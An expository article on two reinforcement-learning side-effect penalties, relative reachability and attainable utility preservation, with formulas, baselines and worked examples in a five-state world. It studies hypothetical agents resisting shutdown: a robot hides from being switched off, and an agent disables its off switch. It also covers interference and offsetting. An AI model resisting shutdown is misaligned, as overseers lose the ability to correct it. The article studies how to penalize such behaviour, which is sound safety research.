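# Penalizing lost attainable value as a way to keep states reachable

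## Being able to reach a state, and why ordinary rewards overlook it

Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation are two methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Both discourage the agent from doing lasting damage during a task by subtracting from its reward when its actions change what it could still achieve afterwards. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018), from the AI laboratory DeepMind, introduced relative reachability. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) built on it with attainable utility preservation.

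### States, actions, rewards and values

Suppose a household robot has to carry a box from the hall to the kitchen. A *state* is a full description of the robot's world at one moment, including where the robot and the box are and whether the vase on the hall floor is broken. An *action* is something the robot can do in one step, such as moving one square to the left or doing nothing, which researchers call a no-op. The *transition function* gives the probability of each possible next state for every state and action. If the robot steps into the vase, the next state contains a broken vase, and no later action leads to a state with a whole one. The *reward* is a number the robot receives after each action, here 1 when the box arrives in the kitchen and 0 otherwise. *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reduces any learning problem to three signals between an agent and its environment: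 actions, states and rewards. Researchers usually call this arrangement a Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action.

A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. To compare policies, designers add up the rewards each one collects, and they usually shrink the rewards that come later with a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, so that a reward at time t counts for γ to the power t. The *optimal value* of a state s, for a given reward function R, is the most that the best policy could collect on average when it starts from s:

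$$V^*_R(s) = \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right], \qquad s_0 = s$$

Turner and colleagues call this quantity attainable utility.

Suppose γ is 0.9. The straight route to the kitchen delivers the box at t = 5 but runs through the vase, and a detour around the vase delivers it at t = 7. The straight route is worth 0.9⁵, about 0.59, and the detour 0.9⁷, about 0.48, so the best policy breaks the vase. More training would not help, because this policy is already optimal for the reward the designer chose, which does not depend on the vase.

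One can also calculate the optimal value of a reward that the robot never receives. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of putting flowers in the vase. Suppose a second reward function gives 1 for doing that. Its optimal value is above zero while the vase is whole. After the collision, it is zero in every state the robot can reach, because no policy can earn the reward. The drop measures a loss of ability, and it occurs even if no one ever asks the robot to arrange flowers.

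### "Return home" and "always be able to return home"

A robot told to "return home" complies by going back to the hall, and a designer can reward it for standing there. A robot told to "always be able to return home" complies even if it stays in the kitchen forever, as long as it could still get back to the hall. The second instruction is about what could happen rather than what does happen.

Suppose the robot walks out of the back door into the garden and stays there. In one house the door swings freely, and in another, otherwise identical house it latches behind the robot for good. The robot passes through the same states and takes the same actions, so a reward that depends only on the current state and action adds up to the same total in both houses, even though the robot could come home only in the first. The difference lies in the transition function, which an ordinary reward function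 does not take as input.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, use a distinction from analytic philosophy between categorical facts, which concern what is the case, and modal facts, which concern what must be, could be or cannot be the case. For example, "nothing travels faster than light" is a categorical claim, while "nothing can travel faster than light" is a stronger, modal one. On their account, rewards concern categorical facts, but many sensible instructions are modal. Their leading example is "you should always be able to return to the start state".

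A designer who knows the house can work around the problem by listing every state from which the hall is unreachable and giving each a reward of −1, though making that list already solves most of the problem. Skalse and Abate accept that this works in any single known environment, but they prove that no single ordinary reward function works in all environments. They also consider the workaround contrary to the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to let people set tasks for environments they have not mapped.

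The same gap appears in the logics engineers use to check software and hardware. Linear temporal logic describes what happens along each run of a system, for instance that every request eventually gets an answer. *CTL\* Synthesis via LTL Synthesis* (2017) points out that this logic cannot express resettability, the important property that there is always a way to reach the reset state. Expressing it requires a logic that can also refer to the runs a system could have taken from each point.

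### Why a designer would care about ability

The vase example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a list of practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. An agent has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. A negative reward for knocking over the vase would fix that one problem, but many other things in a room can go wrong in the same way. *Concrete Problems* mentions shorted sockets and damaged walls, and *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, adds scratched furniture and collisions with people. Nobody can list them all. A reward that covers one aspect of a large environment gives the rest a weight of zero, so an agent that optimizes it may do major damage there for a tiny gain on the task, such as the two steps gained in the example above.

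A ban on all breakage would be wrong too. Krakovna and colleagues compare the vase with a second case, in which an agent's task is to make an omelette. Breaking eggs is as irreversible as breaking a vase, but the agent cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs, while it can cross the room without breaking the vase if it takes some extra time. A good criterion should therefore steer the agent away from the vase and still let it break the eggs. In a blog post on the work, Krakovna (2018, *AI Safety*) defines a side effect as a disruption that is unnecessary for achieving the objective. Under this definition, the same physical event can be a side effect in one task and a necessary part of another.

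Turner and colleagues instead consider what happens when the reward is wrong. They treat writing a reward as a game in rounds, in which the designers supply a reward function, the agent optimizes it, and the designers notice what went wrong and supply a better one. The agent is judged by how well it does on the correct reward over the whole game. In their example, a faulty reward leads a factory robot to break expensive equipment. The designers may fix the reward the same afternoon, but the robot can no longer make any product that needed the equipment. The damage therefore lowers its performance in every later round, whereas an error that leaves the factory intact affects only one round.

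During the early rounds, the designers do not know the correct reward, or they would have used it. Turner and colleagues therefore propose that the agent preserve its ability to pursue many other goals, in the hope that this also preserves its ability to pursue the correct one. They think this hope is reasonable because damage tends to be shared. Spilled paint, for example, sets back every objective that involves a clean floor. Abilities also change together in ordinary life, and they note that someone who goes hiking cannot get to the airport as quickly. Still, this pattern depends on how the world happens to be arranged, and one can imagine environments where it fails.

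Krakovna and colleagues (2020) reach a similar conclusion without assuming any mistake. After the current task, people will want the agent to do other things in the same room, and nobody resets the room in between. Skalse and Abate add a reason related to training in simulation. If the simulator underestimates some danger, an agent that only avoids unsafe states may end up close to one in the real world, whereas an agent that avoids states from which it could quickly reach an unsafe state has some margin.

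### Earlier methods: keep the starting state reachable

Before 2018, the natural way to make an agent keep states reachable was to protect its route back to where it started. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) studies agents that must explore an environment whose transition function they do not yet know. Most exploration algorithms assume that the environment is ergodic, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other, so that, in the paper's words, "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". This assumption fails for a robot helicopter, which cannot recover from a crash. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore restrict the agent to safe policies. A policy is safe at level δ if, when the agent is recalled at a random moment, some return policy would bring it back to its home state with probability at least δ.

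Moldovan and Abbeel's definition of safety applies to whole policies, because the same action in the same state can be part of a safe policy and of an unsafe one, depending for example on how often the agent repeats a risk. A list of forbidden states would therefore not be enough. The definition also requires a single return policy that works given what the agent believes. Suppose two maps of the world are equally likely, and the way back runs through one place on the first map and through a different place on the second. A way back certainly exists, but the agent would have to guess it, so they count the trip as unsafe. They also proved that deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, which makes an efficient exact method very unlikely. Their algorithm instead enforces a stricter condition, which gives a problem that standard methods can solve, and it handled grids of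 up to 50 by 100 squares.

*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) replaced the exact calculation with a learned one. The agent learns two policies together: a forward policy that attempts the task and a reset policy that returns the agent to its starting condition. Before an action chosen by the forward policy takes effect, the algorithm checks the reset policy's estimate of that action's value. If the estimate is below a threshold, the algorithm blocks the action and the reset policy takes over. When the reset reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the value is the probability that a reset would succeed. A neural network can therefore approximate the reachability of the starting condition as it would any other optimal value.

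In simulation, this worked well for its purpose, which was to reduce how often people have to reset robots by hand during training. In a small gridworld, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78 percent without increasing the number of steps needed to solve the task. On an arm that pushes a puck, the method reached the same reward as ordinary training with half the manual resets. On a running robot near a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many resets as ordinary training and ended with a higher reward.

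The criterion handles the single vase correctly, since breaking it is irreversible and the agent can go around it, but it fails as a general guard against side effects when the task itself requires an irreversible act. If the designer imposes it as a constraint, so that the agent must always be able to return to the starting state, the agent may not make an omelette, however large the reward for cooking. If the designer softens it into a penalty, the agent may cook, but the penalty reaches its maximum with the first irreversible act, so breaking a hundred vases is penalized no more than breaking one. The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues gives the example of breaking an egg and starting a kitchen fire, which receive the same penalty. Krakovna's blog post calls this the "what the hell effect", because once the agent has cracked the eggs, it has no further reason to be careful with anything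 else. The criterion also causes problems when other people act in the same environment. A human who eats a meal makes the starting state unreachable, so an agent penalized for losing access to that state gains by taking the food away.

### Charging for lost ability

The two newer penalties keep the idea of reachability but no longer consider only one state. At each step, the algorithm estimates what the agent could still achieve from its current state and from a *baseline* state, such as the one that would have resulted had the agent done nothing. It multiplies the difference by a *penalty weight* and subtracts the result from the task reward. Relative reachability compares how easily the agent could reach every state, and penalizes it for each one that is harder to reach than from the baseline. Attainable utility preservation compares the optimal values of a set of *auxiliary goals*, which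 are reward functions used only to measure ability, and penalizes changes in either direction. Under relative reachability, breaking a second vase adds to the penalty because it makes more states unreachable.

With a suitable penalty weight, the robot avoids breaking the vase but still breaks eggs to make an omelette. Suppose that, for the robot above, the total penalty for a broken vase is 0.3. The straight route is now worth 0.29 and the detour still 0.48, so the robot takes the detour. Suppose an omelette at t = 5 also earns 0.59 and the total penalty for the broken eggs is also 0.3. Cooking is then worth 0.29 and not cooking is worth 0, so the robot cooks. The penalty is the same whether or not the breakage was necessary. It leads to the right choice in both cases because 0.3 is more than the 0.11 gained by taking the straight route and less than the 0.59 earned by the omelette. A designer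 has to find a weight that meets both conditions.

Later work applies similar ideas to language-model agents that operate software. *POLAR* (2026) gives these agents' actions a graded score for reversibility instead of a yes or no. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which covers reversibility classes for AI agents' actions, cites both *Leave no Trace* and the relative reachability paper.

How much protection the penalties offer depends on three things. The first is which claim about the robot's abilities they approximate. A penalty of zero might mean that the robot can still get home, or only that it is no worse placed than if it had stood still. The second is what they miss. Krakovna acknowledges in the post that people may care about some effects that leave the agent's future options as wide as before. The third is how sensitive they are to the choice of auxiliary goals. Turner and colleagues report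 that randomly drawn goals were enough in their small test environments, and if that held elsewhere, the choice would matter little.

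## How the two penalties are calculated

Under both penalties, the total reward for one step has the same form, which Krakovna and colleagues write as

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r(s_t, a_t)$ is the task reward, $s_{t+1}$ is the state that follows the action, $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state and β is the penalty weight. The *deviation measure* d turns the difference between the two states into a number. A designer can choose the baseline and the deviation measure separately.

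A world with five states is enough to show every calculation. A robot starts at Home and can walk to the Hall, but the door locks behind it. It can walk between the Hall and the Balcony in both directions. It can drop from the Balcony into the Garden but cannot climb back, and it can walk between the Garden and the Street in both directions. If it does nothing, it stays where it is.

$$\text{Home} \rightarrow \text{Hall} \leftrightarrow \text{Balcony} \rightarrow \text{Garden} \leftrightarrow \text{Street}$$

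The robot cannot undo two of these moves, leaving Home and dropping into the Garden. The drop is worse because it cuts the robot off from two places (the Hall and the Balcony), while leaving Home cuts it off from one.

### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state, $s'_t = s_0$. It works well when only the agent changes the world. Otherwise the agent is penalized for changes it did not cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands (an example from Turner and colleagues). It may then gain by stopping other people's activities, a behavior researchers call interference.

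The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in now if the agent had never acted. Write $s_t^{(k)}$ for the state at time t if the agent follows its own policy for k steps and does nothing afterwards, so the inaction baseline is $s_t^{(0)}$. This baseline includes changes that would have happened anyway, so the agent isn't penalized for them. But as the agent works, its state moves away from the baseline, and it is penalized for the same difference again at every later step. It may therefore gain by undoing its own work after collecting the reward, which researchers call offsetting.

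Turner and colleagues introduced the *stepwise inaction baseline*, $s_t^{(t-1)}$, which is the state the agent would be in if it had skipped only its last action. With this baseline, the agent is penalized for each effect once, at the step when it causes it, and the penalty for a no-op is zero. Krakovna and colleagues adopted this baseline in a later version of their paper.

In the five-state world, nothing moves unless the robot does, so the starting-state and inaction baselines are always Home. The stepwise baseline is wherever the robot stood one step earlier.

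Turner and colleagues point out that each baseline rests on a different assumption about why the world suits the correct goal. A designer who uses the starting state assumes that things are already well arranged. One who uses inaction assumes that processes already under way will arrange them, and one who uses stepwise inaction assumes that other processes, including people, keep rearranging them in response to the agent.

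The two inaction baselines also depend on what "doing nothing" means. Krakovna and colleagues use a policy that always takes the no-op. In their example, an agent drives a car on a winding road, where a no-op at any moment leads to a crash. Spilling coffee in the car is no worse than a crash, so the agent is not penalized for it. Following the road would be a better default, but such a default is hard to define without referring to the task. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of these methods, extends the concern to any task that causes harm when interrupted suddenly.

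### Reachability

Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as an optimal value. The reward is 1 for reaching y and 0 otherwise, and a discount factor $\gamma_r$ between 0 and 1 shrinks it with time:

$$R(x; y) = \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

$N_\pi(x; y)$ is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y. This number may be random, and it is infinite if the agent never arrives. With $\gamma_r$ = 0.9, the reachability of the Street from Home is 0.9⁴, about 0.66, because the shortest route has four steps. The reachability of the Balcony from the Garden is 0 because the agent cannot get there from the Garden.

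An algorithm can calculate these numbers recursively, because the way from x to y consists of one step to some state z and then the way from z to y:

$$R(x; y) = \gamma_r \max_{a} \sum_{z} p(z \mid x, a)\, R(z; y) \quad \text{for } x \neq y, \qquad R(y; y) = 1$$

Here p(z | x, a) is the probability that action a leads from x to z.

When $\gamma_r$ = 1, the length of the route no longer matters, and reachability becomes the highest probability with which any policy ever gets to y:

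$$R(x; y) = \max_{\pi} P\big(N_\pi(x; y) < \infty\big)$$

Krakovna and colleagues prove this by letting $\gamma_r$ approach 1. For a fixed policy, the discounted reward from each run that reaches the state approaches 1, and runs that never reach it contribute 0, so the average approaches the probability of reaching the state. The rest of the proof shows that the best policy for each discount factor does as well, in the limit, as the policy most likely to reach the state.

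Suppose the Garden had a rotten ladder to the Balcony that held with probability 0.5 and otherwise collapsed for good. The undiscounted reachability of the Balcony from the Garden would be 0.5. If a failed attempt left the ladder standing, the robot could keep trying until it succeeded, so the undiscounted reachability would be 1. The discounted reachability with $\gamma_r$ = 0.9 would be about 0.82, because the attempts take time.

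Without discounting, the recursion alone no longer determines reachability. From the Garden or the Street, the robot can only stay or move to the other, so the recursion requires only that Home be equally reachable from both. The correct value is zero for both, but one for both also solves the recursion, and would mean that the robot can get Home from the Street. According to *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (2025), a paper on checking such calculations, setting every value to 1 always solves the recursion, and the true probabilities are its smallest solution. With $\gamma_r$ = 0.9, zero is the only solution in this example, because each value must equal 0.9 times itself.

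In their experiments, Krakovna and colleagues avoid the false solutions by initially treating each state as reachable only from itself and then adding only the routes their program finds. Suppose the robot has already walked from Home through the Hall to the Balcony and now drops into the Garden for the first time. The program then raises the reachability of the Garden from all three earlier places at once, because each has a known route to the Balcony. This update assumes that the world is deterministic, meaning an action in a given state always has the same result.

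### Unreachability and relative reachability

The *unreachability* measure considers only the way back to the baseline state:

$$d_{UR}(s_t; s'_t) = 1 - R(s_t; s'_t)$$

With undiscounted reachability and the stepwise baseline, the penalty for leaving Home is 1, because the robot cannot get back from the Hall. The penalty for dropping from the Balcony into the Garden is also 1, the maximum, although the drop cuts off twice as many places. Walking between the Hall and the Balcony has no penalty. With $\gamma_r$ = 0.9, the penalty for that walk is 0.1 in either direction, because getting back takes one step.

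*Relative reachability* (RR) instead compares how reachable each state is from the agent's state and from the baseline, and averages the losses:

$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\ 0\big)$$

S is the set of all states and |S| is their number, here 5. The maximum with 0 means that a state counts only if it has become harder to reach. When the robot leaves Home, Home becomes unreachable and the other four places stay reachable, so the measure is 1/5 = 0.2. When it drops from the Balcony into the Garden, it can no longer reach the Hall or the Balcony, so the measure is 2/5 = 0.4. Home does not count again because it was already unreachable from the Balcony.

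The choice of baseline changes these penalties considerably. Suppose the robot walks from Home to the Garden and then stands still. Under the stepwise baseline, its three moves receive penalties of 0.2, 0 and 0.4, and it receives none afterwards. Under the starting-state baseline, the penalty is 0.2 in the Hall, 0.2 on the Balcony and 0.6 in the Garden, and the 0.6 recurs at every step the robot stands there. If the discount factor is 0.9 and the episode never ends, the repeated penalty of 0.6 adds up to 6. A penalty weight that suits one baseline can therefore be far too large or too small for another.

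Discounted RR also penalizes reversible moves. With $\gamma_r$ = 0.9, walking from the Hall to the Balcony puts the Hall one step away and lowers its reachability from 1 to 0.9, for a penalty of 0.1/5 = 0.02. The penalty for the drop is 0.38 instead of 0.4, because the Hall was already one step away, so its reachability falls by 0.9 instead of 1.

The measure's formula takes the maximum for each state separately, so gaining access to one state cannot cancel losing access to another. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with two vases, which an agent can break in either order. There are four states: both intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. If the agent breaks the first vase, it can no longer reach the state with both intact or the state with only the second broken, so the measure is 2/4 relative to the intact state. If the baseline is instead the state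 with only the second vase broken, the agent can reach as many states as it could from the baseline, but the measure is still 1/4 because it cannot reach the baseline state itself. They contrast this with *empowerment*, a measure from information theory of how much control an agent has over future states. If an agent loses one reachable state and gains another, its empowerment may not change.

In the same example, averaging over all states makes the added penalty smaller for each further vase the agent breaks. With n vases there are 2ⁿ states, and after k breakages the agent can still reach 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ of them. Undiscounted RR, measured against the starting state, is therefore 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. Breaking the first vase adds 0.5 to the penalty, the second adds 0.25 and the eighth adds about 0.004. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving the states different weights, perhaps learned from human feedback, because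 people care about some states much more than others. Such weights could also increase the penalty for breaking the eighth vase.

The exact calculation needs the reachability of every state from every state, which is 25 numbers here but too many to compute in a large world. Krakovna and colleagues consider this calculation intractable for anything more complex than gridworlds and suggest using a representative set of states instead.

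### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces the list of states with a list of reward functions. The designer supplies an auxiliary set $\mathcal{R}$ of functions $R_1, R_2$ and so on, none of which has to be the correct reward. For each one, the algorithm needs the action value $Q_{R_i}(s, a)$, which is the most reward of kind i that the best policy could collect if the agent first takes action a in state s. Turner and colleagues then define the penalty for an action as

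$$\text{PENALTY}(s, a) = \sum_{i=1}^{|\mathcal{R}|} \big|\,Q_{R_i}(s, a) - Q_{R_i}(s, \varnothing)\,\big|$$

The symbol ∅ stands for the no-op, so the formula compares acting with not acting at this one step. This is the stepwise inaction baseline. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), treats the other baselines as different choices for the second term in the difference.

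Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the auxiliary set has two goals. One gives a reward of 1 for each step the robot spends in the Street, and the other does the same for the Hall. A robot that stays in the Street forever gets a total discounted reward of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 from the Street goal. The optimal value of the Street goal is 10 in the Street, 9 in the Garden and 8.1 on the Balcony. The optimal value of the Hall goal is 10 in the Hall, 9 on the Balcony and 0 in the Garden. Dropping from the Balcony into the Garden raises the value of the Street goal by 0.9, because the robot is now closer to the Street, and lowers the value of the Hall goal by 9.

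Turner and colleagues' formula uses action values, which begin one step earlier, so both differences are multiplied by the discount factor. For the Street goal, dropping is worth 8.1 and standing still 7.29, a difference of 0.81. For the Hall goal, dropping is worth 0 and standing still 8.1, a difference of 8.1. PENALTY is the sum of the two differences, 8.91.

The gain of 0.81 counts against the robot because the penalty uses the absolute difference. Turner and colleagues explain this choice with a case about shutdown. Suppose someone is about to switch the robot off, and it can prevent this by hiding. A robot that is off can earn no auxiliary reward, so the values for doing nothing are low and hiding raises them. If only losses counted, hiding would not be penalized. Because gains count too, the penalty for resisting shutdown is about as large as the penalty for losing the same amount of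 ability. But Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing gains can also discourage the agent from making desirable changes.

The size of PENALTY depends on the units of the auxiliary rewards, which are arbitrary. Turner and colleagues therefore divide it by a scaling term. If all auxiliary rewards are positive, this can be the total ability the agent would have after a no-op:

$$\text{SCALE}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{|\mathcal{R}|} Q_{R_i}(s, \varnothing)$$

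The full reward, with λ as the penalty weight, is

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s, a) = R(s, a) - \frac{\lambda}{\text{SCALE}(s)} \cdot \text{PENALTY}(s, a)$$

On the Balcony, SCALE is 7.29 + 8.1 = 15.39, so the scaled penalty for the drop is λ times 8.91/15.39, or about 0.58λ. An action that leaves every auxiliary action value at zero has a PENALTY equal to SCALE, so its scaled penalty is λ.

This scaling handles some changes of units but not all. If a designer doubles both auxiliary rewards, PENALTY and SCALE both double and the ratio stays the same. If the designer instead adds 1 to both rewards everywhere, each action value rises by 10. The differences between action values do not change, but SCALE rises to 35.39 and the scaled penalty for the drop falls from 0.58λ to 0.25λ, although the best policy for each auxiliary goal is the same as before. Turner and colleagues offer an alternative in which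 SCALE is the PENALTY of some mild action, and they prove that R_AUP then stays the same if the designer multiplies the auxiliary rewards by a positive constant or adds a constant to them.

The agent does not know the action values in advance and has to learn them. Turner and colleagues use *Q-learning*, a standard method that estimates action values from experience without a model of the world. After every move from s to s′ by action a, the algorithm updates one table of estimates for each auxiliary reward and one for R_AUP itself:

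$$Q_{R_i}(s, a) \leftarrow Q_{R_i}(s, a) + \alpha\Big(R_i(s, a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{R_i}(s', a') - Q_{R_i}(s, a)\Big)$$

The expression in large brackets is the gap between the old estimate and a newer one, which consists of the reward just received and the best estimated value from the next state. The learning rate α sets how much of the gap the algorithm closes. For the R_AUP table, the algorithm first calculates R_AUP from the current auxiliary estimates and then applies the same update rule.

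The reward for the main task therefore keeps changing while the agent learns. Turner and colleagues show that learning still converges. The auxiliary tables do not depend on the R_AUP table, so they converge by the usual theorem for Q-learning. As long as SCALE stays above zero, PENALTY, SCALE and R_AUP then converge too. The agent is then learning from an almost fixed reward, so its table for R_AUP also converges. The proof requires a finite number of states and actions, a discount factor below 1, endless exploration and a suitable schedule for the learning rate.

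The theorem covers only the end of training. If every table starts at the same values, the estimates for dropping and for standing still are equal until the robot has tried some moves, so it may well drop into the Garden before it has learned the penalty for dropping. Turner and colleagues state that they are concerned with the final policy and leave safety during learning to other methods.

### One formula for both

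Krakovna and colleagues show that RR and AUP are two cases of a single formula, which they call a *value-difference measure*:

$$d_{VD}(s_t; s'_t) = \sum_{x} w_x\, f\big(V_x(s'_t) - V_x(s_t)\big)$$

The sum is over sources of value, indexed by x. $V_x(s)$ is how much value the agent could attain from source x starting in state s, $w_x$ is that source's weight, and f turns each difference into a penalty.

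| | Relative reachability | Attainable utility preservation |
|---|---|---|
| Source of value x | each state | each auxiliary reward function |
| Value $V_x(s)$ | reachability of x from s | optimal value of x from s |
| Cost f(d) | max(d, 0), losses only | \|d\|, losses and gains |
| Weight $w_x$ | 1/\|S\| | 1/\|$\mathcal{R}$\| or 1/SCALE |

Krakovna and colleagues give AUP the constant weight 1/|$\mathcal{R}$|, while Naiff and Goel use Turner and colleagues' scaling term, which varies from state to state. The choice of f is independent of the other choices, so a designer can also count gains in RR or ignore them in AUP. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) ignores gains in AUP. It uses a stepwise inaction baseline and averages only the negative changes in a set of auxiliary action values.

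AUP reduces to RR when the auxiliary set contains one reward function for each state, which gives a reward of 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, and the agent can receive each state's reward only once per episode. The two penalties must also use the same baseline and weights, and AUP must count only losses in attainable value.

The condition on repeated rewards matters because the Hall goal above gives a reward for every step in the Hall. Its value from the Balcony is 9, whereas the reachability of the Hall from the Balcony is 0.9. In the five-state world, the robot can stay in any place indefinitely, so the value of a goal that gives a reward of 1 per step is always 10 times its reachability. Suppose the auxiliary set has one such goal for each of the five places. When the robot drops, the Hall goal loses 9 and the Balcony goal loses 10. Dividing the total of 19 by 10, and then by 5 for the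 average, gives 0.38, the same as discounted RR. When Turner and colleagues ran RR in their own program, they instead clipped the action values to between 0 and 1 to remove the effect of repeated rewards.

The table below lists the penalty for each move on the robot's way from Home to the Street, before multiplying by the penalty weight. All figures use the stepwise baseline, and the AUP column uses the Street and Hall goals.

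| Move | Unreachability, undiscounted | RR, undiscounted | RR, discount 0.9 | AUP, discount 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home to Hall | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.11 |
| Hall to Balcony | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Balcony to Garden | 1 | 0.4 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Garden to Street | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

Under AUP, the penalty for leaving Home is about the same as for an ordinary reversible step. Neither auxiliary goal gives any reward at Home, so losing access to Home adds nothing to the penalty. The whole 0.11 comes from getting closer to the Hall and the Street. Different auxiliary goals would give different figures.

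In large worlds, the agent may never return to exactly the same state, even if it comes very close. Krakovna and colleagues therefore define a softer version of reachability, with a distance δ between states:

$$R_\delta(x; y) = \max_{\pi} \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} (1 - \gamma_r)\, \gamma_r^t\ \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\delta(s_t,\, y)}\right], \qquad s_0 = x$$

The agent earns almost 1 per step when it is close to y and almost nothing when it is far away. The factor 1 − $\gamma_r$ divides by 10, as above. If δ is 0 for identical states and infinite for all others, the formula reduces to ordinary reachability.

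### Effects that arrive later

The stepwise baseline can miss delayed damage. Suppose the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, and the vase falls off and breaks two steps later. Right after the action, the vase is still whole, so the agent gets no penalty. When the vase breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had skipped its latest action, so the baseline also contains a broken vase and there is still no penalty.

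Turner and colleagues give a similar example with an off switch. The agent will shut down unless it disables the switch within the first two steps, and its only auxiliary goal rewards staying on. If the agent disables the switch at step 1, comparing that action with a single no-op gives a penalty of only 1 by their calculation, because the best policy for staying on could still disable the switch at step 2. Comparing it with actual shutdown would give a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), or 10 with a discount factor γ of 0.9.

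The remedy is an *inaction rollout*, in which a model of the world predicts what happens if the agent does nothing from now on. The algorithm runs one rollout from the agent's state and one from the baseline state and compares the two. Turner and colleagues compare them at a single later time, step 9 in their experiments. This is easy to compute, but it misses anything that happens after that step. Krakovna and colleagues instead average over the whole rollout:

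$$RV_x(s_t) = (1 - \gamma) \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, V_x\big(s_{t+k}^{(t)}\big)$$

This *rollout value* then replaces $V_x$ in the value-difference formula. For example, suppose the value is the undiscounted reachability of a state with an intact vase, and the rollout uses γ = 0.9. If the vase is not on the belt, the rollout value is 1. If it is on the belt, the reachability is 1 for two steps and 0 afterwards, so the rollout value is 0.1 × (1 + 0.9) = 0.19. The agent is therefore penalized for a loss of 0.81 when it puts the vase on the belt. If the vase would break after 20 steps instead, the loss would be only 0.12, because the average gives distant steps little weight.

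In a deterministic world, the algorithm can use a recursion instead of adding up the whole series. If I(s) is the state that follows s after a no-op, then $RV_x(s) = (1 - \gamma)\,V_x(s) + \gamma\,RV_x(I(s))$. The paper multiplies both terms by 1 − γ, which does not follow from its definition. In the five-state world, a no-op leaves the state unchanged, so rollouts don't change any figure in the table.

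Rollouts still do not give the agent a reason to repair delayed damage. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that has to leave a house to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase inside. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the rollout predicts the breakage. Once the agent is outside, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so leaving the door open adds no penalty and the agent has no reason to spend an extra step closing it. In a baseline that runs from the start of the episode, the agent is still in the house and the vase is intact, so closing the door reduces the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues recommend this baseline for that reason, although it brings back offsetting. They argue that a better task reward can prevent the harmful kind, for example by rewarding every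 state in which a rescued vase is whole instead of rewarding the rescue once.

### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

The same 2020 paper also turns the prospect of later tasks in the same environment into a formula. The agent receives an extra reward for how well it could do on one further, still unknown task if it started from its current state:

$$r_{\text{aux}} = \beta D \sum_i F(i)\, V_i^*(s_T)$$

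Future task i is to reach a goal state $g_i$, and F(i) is the probability of that task, which Krakovna and colleagues set to 1/|S| for every state. $V_i^*(s_T)$ is the optimal value of the task from the current state, which is the discounted reachability of $g_i$. D is 1 if the current task has just ended and 1 − γ otherwise, because the method treats the discount factor γ as the probability that the current task continues for another step, so a new task begins with probability 1 − γ. If the only possible future task were to return to the starting state, this formula would give the older reward for reversibility.

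In this form, the agent again gains by taking a person's meal away, because that keeps more goals reachable. Krakovna and colleagues therefore add a reference agent, which has followed the baseline policy, for example doing nothing, since the start of the episode. The agent and the reference agent both head for $g_i$, and the reward arrives only when both have got there. If the agent needs N steps and the reference agent needs N′, the value of the task is

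$$\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{\max(N,\ N')}\right]$$

In a deterministic world, the numbers of steps are fixed. Call them n for the agent and n′ for the reference agent. The later arrival decides the reward, so the value is the smaller of γⁿ and γⁿ′. The RR term for the same state is max(0, γⁿ′ − γⁿ), and the two are linked by

$$\max(0,\ \gamma^{n'} - \gamma^{n}) = \gamma^{n'} - \min(\gamma^{n},\ \gamma^{n'})$$

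The term γⁿ′ depends only on the reference agent, so the agent's actions cannot change it. Maximizing the future-task reward is therefore the same as minimizing the RR penalty with the inaction baseline. In the five-state world with γ = 0.9, the reference agent stays at Home, and γⁿ′ averages 0.819 over the five places. The average of the smaller values and RR add up to 0.819 whether the robot is in the Hall (0.619 and 0.2) or the Garden (0.277 and 0.542).

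The factor D does not affect the match here, because the discounted D factors add up to 1 no matter when the task ends. The robot therefore cannot collect more of the constant 0.819 by finishing earlier or later. However, the match depends on the baseline. Under the stepwise baseline, the comparison state is where the robot was one step ago, so γⁿ′ depends on the robot's earlier moves and no longer drops out.

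The two methods can give different results in random environments. Suppose a goal state can be reached with probability 0.5 from both the agent's current state and the baseline state, and γ is close to 1. RR finds no loss. The future-task formula treats the outcomes of the agent and the reference agent as independent, so both reach the goal with probability 0.25. If the agent now makes its own arrival certain, this probability rises to 0.5, while RR stays at zero because it ignores gains. The future-task reward therefore encourages the agent to do better than the baseline, which the reference agent was supposed to prevent.

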